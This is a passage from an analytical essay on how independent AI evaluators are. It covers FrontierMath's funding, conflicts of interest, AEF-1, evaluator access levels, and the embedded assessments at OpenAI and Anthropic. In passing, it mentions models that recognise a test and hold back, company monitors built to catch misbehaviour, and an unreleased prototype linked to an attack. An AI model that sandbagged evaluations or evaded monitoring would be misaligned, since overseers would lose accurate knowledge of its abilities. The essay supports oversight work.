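OpenAI's role went beyond funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to all the problems and to all the solutions except those for a *holdout set* of 50. The holdout set was meant to let Epoch check that a model's score did not depend on having seen the answers. But the set was still unfinished in January, and Epoch's lead on the project said the institute could not vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model on that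 set.

OpenAI said that it had not used any FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. This may well be true, since the company had received the problems only shortly before the announcement. In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to train on the material, and that developers benefit from uncontaminated tests. One reader replied "Get that agreement in writing", and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse.

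The complaint was serious whether or not OpenAI misused the problems. For a month, people who saw the 25% score OpenAI reported did not know that it owned the test, and the contract had let OpenAI decide when they could find out. A rule against payment for running evaluations would not have helped, because OpenAI had paid for building one. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that the boundary between the two is sometimes blurred.

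Besiroglu admitted in the LessWrong discussion that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more transparent. The institute now promises to disclose all research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Our World in Data also explains, in a note on its FrontierMath data, that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested. Such a note is probably the most useful remedy, because a reader who sees only the chart can still find out about the conflict.

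Epoch has kept working for developers. Its client list for 2024 to 2026 has three entries each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one each for xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's entries for 2026 are an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a new set of open problems. Google DeepMind paid for model evaluations in 2025. Other clients include the EU AI Office, the British government, METR and the hedge fund Bridgewater. Before taking a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It charges clients at least what industry consultants do, to avoid subsidising them.

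It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio, because it expects these to do well in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives an institute that measures AI progress a financial stake in that progress. A sceptic can now at least take all of this into account, which was impossible in December 2024.

### Does a charity in the middle break the link?

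On November 28, 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued that money from philanthropists does not make evaluators independent either. His target was the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had called for developers to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He drew a map of their funding and staff, and summarised the pattern as follows. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and people move freely among all three. (The staff ties raise separate questions, which the next section takes up.)

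Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would think that putting a charity between the oil companies and the evaluator had removed the companies' influence. He then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

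Funders of evaluators do overlap with investors in AI developers. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given Epoch $600,000. The overlap may soon grow. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, which the newsletter put at up to $37.8 billion based on the company's valuation at the time. The pledge names no recipients, but the founders come from the philanthropic network that already funds AI safety research. If much of this money reached evaluators through a charity, the charity would be passing on a developer's own shares.

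Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some donors have moved their AI holdings into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold their shares. He answers that his point is about the structure and how the public perceives it, whatever the individuals intend. That seems to answer those replies, but there are better ones.

One reply is that the oil analogy gets the donors' motives wrong. An oil company that funded "Cleaner Futures" would presumably want to hear that oil was safe. Moskovitz and Tallinn have spent years funding people who say that AI may be extremely dangerous. If their money biases evaluators, it probably biases them towards alarm. This is a good answer to someone who fears a whitewash but a poor one to someone who already suspects the evaluators of ideology. Even the direction of the financial interest is unclear, since alarming findings can also serve as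 advertising for the developer, as Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*.

A second reply is that a foundation influences an evaluator differently from the way a plant influences its auditor. In Gujarat the plant could drop an auditor over one unwelcome report and hire a more lenient one the next year. A foundation that gives general support does not order particular reports and has no immediate use for a favourable verdict on a particular model. It is more likely to influence which questions the evaluator studies. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations required any new benchmark it would fund to be relevant to global catastrophic risk. A donor can legitimately want that, but an evaluator that relied on such grants would have less reason to study, say, whether chatbots give bad medical advice. It could be honest in every report and still give the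 public a lopsided picture.

Bak-Coleman's map shows connections and does not identify any finding that a donor changed. But the lack of a known case is only slight evidence that there are none. The false reports in Gujarat looked normal until somebody measured the same chimneys again, and nobody has yet done the equivalent for AI risk assessments.

On balance, Bak-Coleman goes too far when he says the evaluators' independence is only apparent, because a foundation has less power over its grantees than a client has over its auditor. His worry about concentrated funding is much harder to dismiss. When one foundation supplies 96% of an institute's listed donations, the staff will know that the institute depends on it, even if the foundation never asks for anything.

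### Who could punish an unwelcome finding?

Every funder has some interest, so it is more useful to ask who could punish an evaluator for reporting something unwelcome, and how easily.

| Source of money | Who could punish the evaluator | How |
|---|---|---|
| The developer under test | That developer | Hire someone else next time |
| One large foundation | The foundation | Decline to renew the grant |
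| A voluntary industry pool | The developers, acting together | Stop contributing |
| A compulsory levy with random assignment | The administrator or the legislature | Remove the evaluator from the list, or cut the levy |
| A government budget | Ministers and legislators | Cut the budget or narrow the remit |
| Insurers | The insurers | Use a more convenient assessor |
| Many small donors | No single donor | Stop giving, if many do so at once |
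| An endowment | Almost nobody | – |

Recent rules mostly favour the arrangement in the first row. As Charnock and colleagues note, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law. The White House accord similarly leaves the six companies to hire their own auditors. An auditor may still do honest work under these rules. But the plants in Gujarat also hired their own auditors, under a regulator that could strike off any who lied.

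The most developed alternative is a common fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into the fund. For companies that invest between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors, who would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

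This would remove a single developer's power to dismiss its evaluator, which is the most dangerous power in the table. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, and contributions would apparently be voluntary, so a company that disliked a report could stop paying. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in Gujarat and wanted the regulator to treat non-payment as an offence in itself. An AI levy would need similar enforcement.

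Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, where the researchers could draw on dozens of certified firms that did much the same job. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks. Because a biosecurity group could not usefully examine a company's network defences, the administrator would have to draw lots among the two or three organisations competent in each subject, and a developer could guess which one would be picked. Even so, the developer would not be choosing its evaluator, and the evaluator would have no future contract to protect.

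Government funding moves the decision from developers to politicians, who may have their own reasons to want good news about a national industry. It can also make an evaluator less dependent on a single foundation, as the UK AI Security Institute's support for METR presumably does.

Insurers might be good payers for evaluations because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that pass credible assessments, but concede that AI's risks may be too large and widespread for ordinary insurance and that strong liability laws would have to come first. An insurer also has little reason to worry about a catastrophe so large that it would bankrupt the insurer anyway. Insurers also compete for customers, so one that wanted a developer's business might prefer a lenient assessor, much as investors got ratings that suited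 their positions.

With many small donors, no individual has much power over the evaluator, but it is hard to raise enough money this way. It would take more than 227,000 donations of $100 to match Epoch's grant of October 2026. An evaluator that relied on small donations might also find that frightening reports bring in more money than dull ones. Small donations are probably more useful as a reserve that would let an evaluator survive for a year after offending its main funder.

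An endowment gives the most protection but is the least likely to happen. An organisation that spends $20 million a year and draws 4% a year from its investments would need about $500 million. That money would protect it from punishment for unwelcome findings, but would also make careless work harder to punish. Its trustees would also need to avoid AI shares, which is difficult with a broad market fund.

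None of these arrangements guarantees the evaluator access to what it needs to examine. Even an evaluator funded entirely by an endowment would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or read internal records, and a developer that disliked its last report could refuse. A levy could deal with this if the law imposing it also required companies to admit whichever evaluator the administrator sent. In Gujarat, the regulator sent the letter announcing the new rules, and the plants had to let the auditors in.

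## Can people with ties to the companies judge them fairly?

Even an evaluator with secure funding has to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of them have worked for a developer or could get a job with one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, writes in its fundraising appeal that developers' arguments about safety increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR competes directly with developers for people who can assess those arguments, and its *Careers* page lists base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

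The two groups also mix socially. METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question "No". Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that accountants' independence rules would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

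### The ties that critics point to

One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit where METR began. Christiano has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended.

So the investigator's spouse was not helping to govern the company's foundation during the investigation. The reply does not say when Christiano and OpenAI first discussed the position. A sceptic would want that date too, because the prospect of a position can influence people before they hold it. Curi reports no sign that it affected the findings. The marriage matters more for the two further assessments that OpenAI now plans with METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a parallel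 pilot in which the evaluator can take disputes about access and redactions to a committee of the same foundation's board. An evaluator married to a board member should not take part in any of OpenAI's assessments.

In a second case, which is harder to defend, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing how far AI had sped up research there. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that METR had disclosed this in its own report. In the same report, METR answered "No" to a standard question about whether any evaluation staff were also working for the developer, which was true but not very informative.

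Research on credit rating provides some evidence on how job prospects affect evaluators. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before leaving, these analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers, but not to the other companies they covered. But in *The Job Rating Game* (2020), Kempf found that investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been accurate. The general prospect of a job in industry may therefore make an evaluator more careful, while the prospect of a job at the company under assessment gives the evaluator a reason to favour it.

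The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct requires an auditor who starts discussing a job with a client to tell the audit firm and leave the engagement until the talks are over. METR could have followed the same rule, unless it could show that nobody else was able to do that person's part of the work.

Former employees are the most common case and the most ambiguous one. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited there in a May 2026 report that evaluated OpenAI among others. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI might persuade people too well, and is listed as a contributor in OpenAI's GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Curi adds that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR.

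A former employee knows which records exist and which reassuring explanations to distrust. They may also own shares, have friends on the old team or bear a grudge, which would bias their work in different directions. Some former employees may not be free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a web forum post from 2024, estimated that more than 500 former OpenAI staff might have signed agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed. Several of these people had moved into safety evaluation or AI policy. OpenAI said that year that it would release most former staff from these terms, but an evaluator should still ask new recruits about such agreements as well as about shares.

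### Shared beliefs

Critics can accuse evaluators of ideology wherever those evaluators used to work. Curi reports a related complaint from some White House officials and AI executives that the existing safety groups are too close to the leading developers. In a broader attack on X, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) describes METR, its funders and the organisations that publicise AI risk as an "ideological monoculture" whose members "just shuffle between organizations".

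Bass also writes that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Bass's evidence is that a foundation with a large holding of Anthropic stock funds much of the surrounding field. That raises the concern about donors' investments discussed in the previous section, but it is far from showing that Anthropic pays METR. Someone who rejects everything Bass says about money could still think that METR's staff agree with one another too much.

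The usual reply is that the field is small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judge what models can do. This explains the job histories quite well but the shared beliefs less so, because many people who can design an experiment, attack a computer network or criticise a statistical argument have no connection to effective altruism. An evaluator could probably find staff with other views, though it might have to teach them how frontier models work.

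The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) lists "intellectual beliefs" as a possible conflict of interest, beside personal relationships and academic rivalry. Journals nonetheless concentrate on money, which is understandable because people can sell shares before starting work but can't discard their opinions. Anyone who has thought for long about whether AI will end in catastrophe has an opinion on it, and a rule that excluded everyone with strong views would leave few informed evaluators. It would presumably also have to exclude people who are confident that the danger is imaginary. Having people with different views examine the same evidence is more practical.

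### What AEF-1 requires

The field's main written rules on conflicts of interest are in AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes it, and METR, one of the evaluators it applies to, helped write it. There is a precedent for this, since American accountants largely regulated themselves until 2002, but the scandals that ended that arrangement are a reason to be wary of it.

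AEF-1 rules out one kind of tie directly, requiring in section 2.2 that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". For other ties it relies mainly on disclosure. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, requirement 2.3 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and a checklist covers particular ties, such as current jobs and ownership stakes.

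Bak-Coleman thinks the checklist has many gaps. He illustrates this with a parable about the rag dolls Raggedy Ann and Andy, siblings who found an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves the company, and starts an evaluator with funding from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. Andy also worries that he would lose future invitations if he wrote a critical report, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

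Bak-Coleman draws comparisons with conflict-of-interest policies in science and medicine, which are older and often shorter. The ICMJE's policy is about one page long, compared with 19 pages for AEF-1. The journal *PNAS* specifies how far back past interests count. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology limit what experts with conflicts may do in writing their guidelines for doctors. The table also includes some rules from accounting.

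| Tie | AEF-1 | Stricter practice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Past job or consulting | The question covers only simultaneous work | *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months |
| Talks about a future job | No specific question | Accountants must leave the engagement |
| A rival developer's stake in the evaluator | Disclosure, with no express bar on control by a rival | The heart associations bar people with ties to a competing product from voting |
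| Family | Spouses, partners and dependants, for direct shareholdings | US securities rules also cover an auditor's parents, siblings and adult children if they hold financial reporting roles at the client |
| Hope of future access | No specific question | Little equivalent, since companies cannot usually refuse to have an auditor |

The general wording of section 2.4 partly addresses these concerns. Talks about a job are clearly a potential conflict of interest, so an evaluator who hid them would break the standard regardless of the checklist, and METR did disclose its evaluator's talks. Bak-Coleman is right, though, that the evaluator could still call the assessment independent. Cunningham's case shows the weakness of relying on general wording. The AEF-1 checklist for the May report doesn't mention his former job, although he had announced his move in notes dated the previous September,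 well within the 48-month window that *PNAS* uses. Perhaps METR thought that a former job was not a conflict. A checklist question about the past four years would have settled the matter, and the Forum could easily add one.

The criticism about rivals is sound in principle, but its main example is weaker. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI may deserve as much attention. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The main audience for Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's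 own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

One advantage of an evaluator with ties to a rival is that a rival has every reason to look hard for problems. Elon Musk publicly suggested in September that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. A clean verdict from a competitor would be quite persuasive because it would go against the competitor's own interest, but a damning one would be nearly worthless unless outsiders could check it.

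Disclosure forms can do little about an evaluator's hope of future access. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Any evaluator that needs a developer's permission to do its work will struggle to be operationally independent. A checklist question about this dependence would only produce the same "Yes" from every evaluator in every report.

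Bak-Coleman's last complaint is that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce discloses more than the standard requires. It reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies, a stricter policy than in its earlier appeal.

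### The reasonable outsider

METR's own policy uses the reasonable-outsider test that Bak-Coleman borrowed for his argument about funding. This test is broader than any checklist. METR promises to mitigate the conflicts it identifies where possible and to disclose the rest. Universities use similar wording. Under Dartmouth's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, for example, the test is whether an outside interest might lead "an independent observer reasonably to question" someone's decisions.

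This test would catch Andy's sister, a former flatmate and most other ties that a list would miss. It would surely catch the job talks, because almost anyone would trust an evaluator less on learning that the company being evaluated might soon pay their salary. But the evaluator has to guess what an outsider would think, and people inside a close-knit field are poor judges of how it looks to strangers. Someone who has worked beside developers' employees for years may sincerely believe that no reasonable person would mind.

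An evaluator could reduce this problem by letting an actual outsider apply the test. A retired judge or an auditor from another industry could read the staff's declarations in confidence and decide who should withdraw. This would also protect people's privacy, which matters when the tie is a marriage or a former relationship.

Other evaluators use narrower rules that are easier to apply. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Apollo also refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome. Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. It treats the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as part of OpenAI for this purpose. Neither rule mentions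 former employment.

### Does disclosure help?

Much of this system is based on the idea that readers can correct for a conflict once they know about it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested that idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, volunteers estimated the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from a second volunteer, who had examined the jar closely. The estimators earned money for accuracy. Some advisers also earned money when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimate was too high.

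Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid for high estimates suggested about $20 if the estimator did not know about the incentive and about $24 if the estimator did. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average estimate was about $18, compared with $17 for those who did not know of the conflict and $14 for those whose advisers were paid for accuracy. Disclosure therefore left estimators slightly worse off.

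The researchers suggested two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. The advisers may have expected estimators to discount the advice and raised their figures to compensate. They may also have felt freer to mislead people who had received a warning.

It would be a mistake to apply this result mechanically to AI, because the advisers were students with small sums at stake, no reputations to protect and no colleagues to check their figures. The finding about readers is probably more worrying. Someone who learns that one member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic can't tell whether to discount the conclusion by 2% or 50%. METR could help by stating which parts of the work that person did and whether the conclusion would hold without those parts.

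In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigour and in who funded them. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, whether the trials were rigorous or weak. A technically able sceptic might similarly stop reading an AI evaluation on seeing a conflict statement, even if the methods were excellent.

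Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept one. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice was less biased as a result. This is a good reason to add specific questions to AEF-1, even if few people read the answers. If METR had known it would have to tick "Yes" beside a question about job talks, it might have moved the evaluator to other work.

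### Recusal, cooling-off, rotation and mixed panels

Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest stays out of a particular evaluation, is easy when someone else can do the job. METR lists around 25 technical staff on its website, so it can usually spare one. But only two or three people may understand a given subject, and the one who has just left the developer may understand it best. That person could brief the team, answer questions and correct factual errors without drafting the conclusions.

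It also matters who decides whether someone has a conflict of interest. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI must approve the embedded staff and can screen them for conflicts. A company has good reason to keep a rival's shareholder away from its secrets, but it could use the same power to reject a known critic. The evaluator should make these decisions, and the developer should only be able to object. The final report should include the number of people the developer turned away.

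OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in its protocols for embedded assessments. A cooling-off period can stop people from evaluating a company they recently left, or from joining one they have just evaluated. The second kind addresses the job talks directly, because evaluators have less to gain from pleasing a company that cannot hire them for a year.

Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm cannot audit a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked for the firm and helped audit that company during the previous year. The firm would lose the client, so it has a reason to care where its staff go.

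Such a rule would be harsher in AI. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a ban on joining any company that METR had recently evaluated would close most of the frontier industry to its staff. Many good candidates would then go straight to a developer. A narrower rule would bar only the people who worked on an evaluation, and only from joining the company they evaluated. Twelve months seems reasonable, perhaps with some pay from the evaluator for anyone who has to wait between jobs.

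Assigning former employees to a different developer for the first year or two makes sense only if they first sell any shares in their old company. Otherwise, it can replace one conflict of interest with another. For example, a former Anthropic employee who still held Anthropic shares would be judging OpenAI, a direct competitor.

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it to step down after five years, and regulators added a five-year wait before they can return. The audit firm itself can stay indefinitely. This rotation is meant to stop examiners from growing too comfortable, but if Chiodo is right that friendships begin with the Friday drinks, five years would be far too long for someone who sits among a developer's staff every day. The limit for embedded evaluators should probably be closer to one year. On shorter stays, evaluators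 spend a larger share of their time learning the company's systems, and Transluce may spend most of its six weeks at OpenAI doing that.

Rotation may also not achieve much by itself, since Gujarat's old rules already required it. In AI, the replacement would often come from the same social circle as the person leaving.

Of these remedies, only panels of people with mixed views deal with shared beliefs. The heart associations let experts with relevant ties join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. They have also long required that the chair and most members of a guideline committee have no such ties. An AI evaluator could similarly have former employees of AI developers explain the evidence, and let a majority of people from elsewhere, such as statisticians, security engineers and economists, decide what the report concludes.

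Ties to a single company may bias people's judgement more than ties to several competitors. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Pham-Kanter examined votes cast between 1997 and 2011 by about 1,400 members of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. Members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members with ties to both that company and its competitors did not show this tendency to vote in its favour. The study was observational, and companies may choose advisers who already like their products. But it suggests that an AI evaluator who has worked with four developers is less of a concern than one who has spent their whole career at the company under review.

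A mixed panel has costs of its own. More people would see confidential material, which developers will resist, and members new to the field might accept whatever the insiders chose to show them. Somebody also has to pick the members, and a developer or evaluator that picked only polite sceptics would defeat the purpose. (Letting opponents help to design the tests is a further step, and a later section considers it.)

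The panel would be most useful for judgements based on ambiguous evidence, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic. It would add little to a measured score that outsiders can reproduce. If a statistician with no ties to AI companies or to effective altruism saw the evidence behind such a judgement and agreed with it, both kinds of sceptic would have some reason to reconsider. If the statistician disagreed, the panel should publish the dissent with the report.

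## What must an evaluator be allowed to see and to publish?

Even when a panel has no ties to the industry, the developer decides what the panel can see and what it can publish for the public to judge. A contract sets these limits for most outside evaluations of unreleased models. Two equally skilled and honest evaluators working under different terms can therefore produce reports that deserve very different amounts of trust.

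### Levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" but does not define the phrase. In January 2026 Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed a taxonomy to fill the gap, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separated what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator gets. They then described three levels:

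- **AL1** is *black-box* access with minimal information. The evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer does.
- **AL2** is *grey-box* access with substantial information. The evaluator gets a partial view of what lies behind the answers, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- **AL3** is *white-box* access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine the model's internal workings directly.

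A single success proves that a model can do something, so AL1 is enough for a claim like "this model can exploit that software flaw". Showing that a model can't do something is much harder, because it may have failed only because the evaluator prompted it badly, a safeguard blocked the answer, or the model recognised the test and held back. Each further level lets the evaluator rule out more of these explanations.

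Even white-box access covers only the model. In its argument for embedding, Apollo Research pointed out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. To judge those procedures, an evaluator needs a fourth level of access, something like an employee's access to records and colleagues.

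| Access | A claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Public interface, or AL1 | The model can do this task |
| AL2 | The model failed at this task despite serious attempts to draw the ability out |
| AL3 | The model's internals show no sign of a hidden ability, as far as current methods can tell |
| Employee-like access | Training did not reward this behaviour, and the company's monitors would probably catch it |

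In practice the levels overlap. In September METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR could query the model and see its reasoning for ten business days. But it ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's draft, although METR approved the final text. METR explained all this on the same page as its findings, which are best read as an informed opinion on Anthropic's own data.

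### What the embedded programmes allow

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators access like an employee's. Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). This open letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the developer, keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with it.
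2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different views and expertise, and they may report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms. Developers may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues regardless.
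5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Three of the programmes have published enough of their terms to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11 weeks for the first assessment, with wider access from October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
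| Systems seen | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| Unreleased models | In the first assessment, scores but no use of the models | Use of selected ones | Use of at least one, but no publication of the results |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
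| What the evaluator may say about gaps | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions limit the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions |

Anthropic comes closer to meeting the letter's fifth condition. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and desks, but Anthropic can still require redactions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their access nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and that the company cannot veto METR's risk analysis. Transluce, by contrast, says its access at OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's.

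Both companies ask for broader redaction rights than the letter would allow. "Non-public information" covers almost everything an evaluator would learn inside the company. Apollo's terms are better because they forbid redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable, but a developer can usually find another reason to redact it.

Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for this work, but both accept computing resources and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. If Transluce objects to a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go straight to the committee. The committee, which sits above OpenAI's management, will receive the full, unredacted report whether or not Transluce appeals.

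OpenAI's other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, are quite different. METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR would set its own priorities within that run. Choosing the largest run is a good rule because it stops the developer from offering its tidiest one. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers may well make the models safer, but it is hard to count it as evaluation on the public's behalf.

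### The critics, and three dismissals

Mowshowitz is pleased that the OpenAI programme exists but thinks the company has retreated from Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

The terms are easy to criticise. OpenAI selects the tests that Transluce may review and decides whether it may see more. Six weeks gives Transluce little time to discover that the important records are outside that selection. The worst restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found misbehaviour in a model like the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

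OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase and says it matches access to what each evaluation needs. It also presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that last claim plausible, but the commitments in the accord fall short of what Altman had promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, which gives some support to OpenAI's description of a first phase, but they have not settled the details.

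Contact with staff is probably the hardest thing for a contract to guarantee. On October 9, five weeks before it announced the pilots, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open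 disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the records, and the two may overlap, since someone could break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an evaluator. But OpenAI's remaining staff have heard both Korbak's account and the company's, and a cautious engineer might now say less to METR whichever is true.

The open letter would protect evaluators from retaliation, but none of its conditions protects the employees who talk to them. Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps keep unverified claims out of print, but it also means that Apollo may take an engineer's awkward disclosure to management for confirmation. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to attest, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards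 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. A contract could also promise that nobody will face discipline for answering an evaluator's question honestly.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best example so far of what good access achieves and how much of what evaluators learn reaches readers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR devoted the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to the study between August 12 and October 29. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

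Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists METR's lack of unrestricted access to unreleased models among the study's limitations. However, Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR never asked to try those models and got more access than it expected, even though Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

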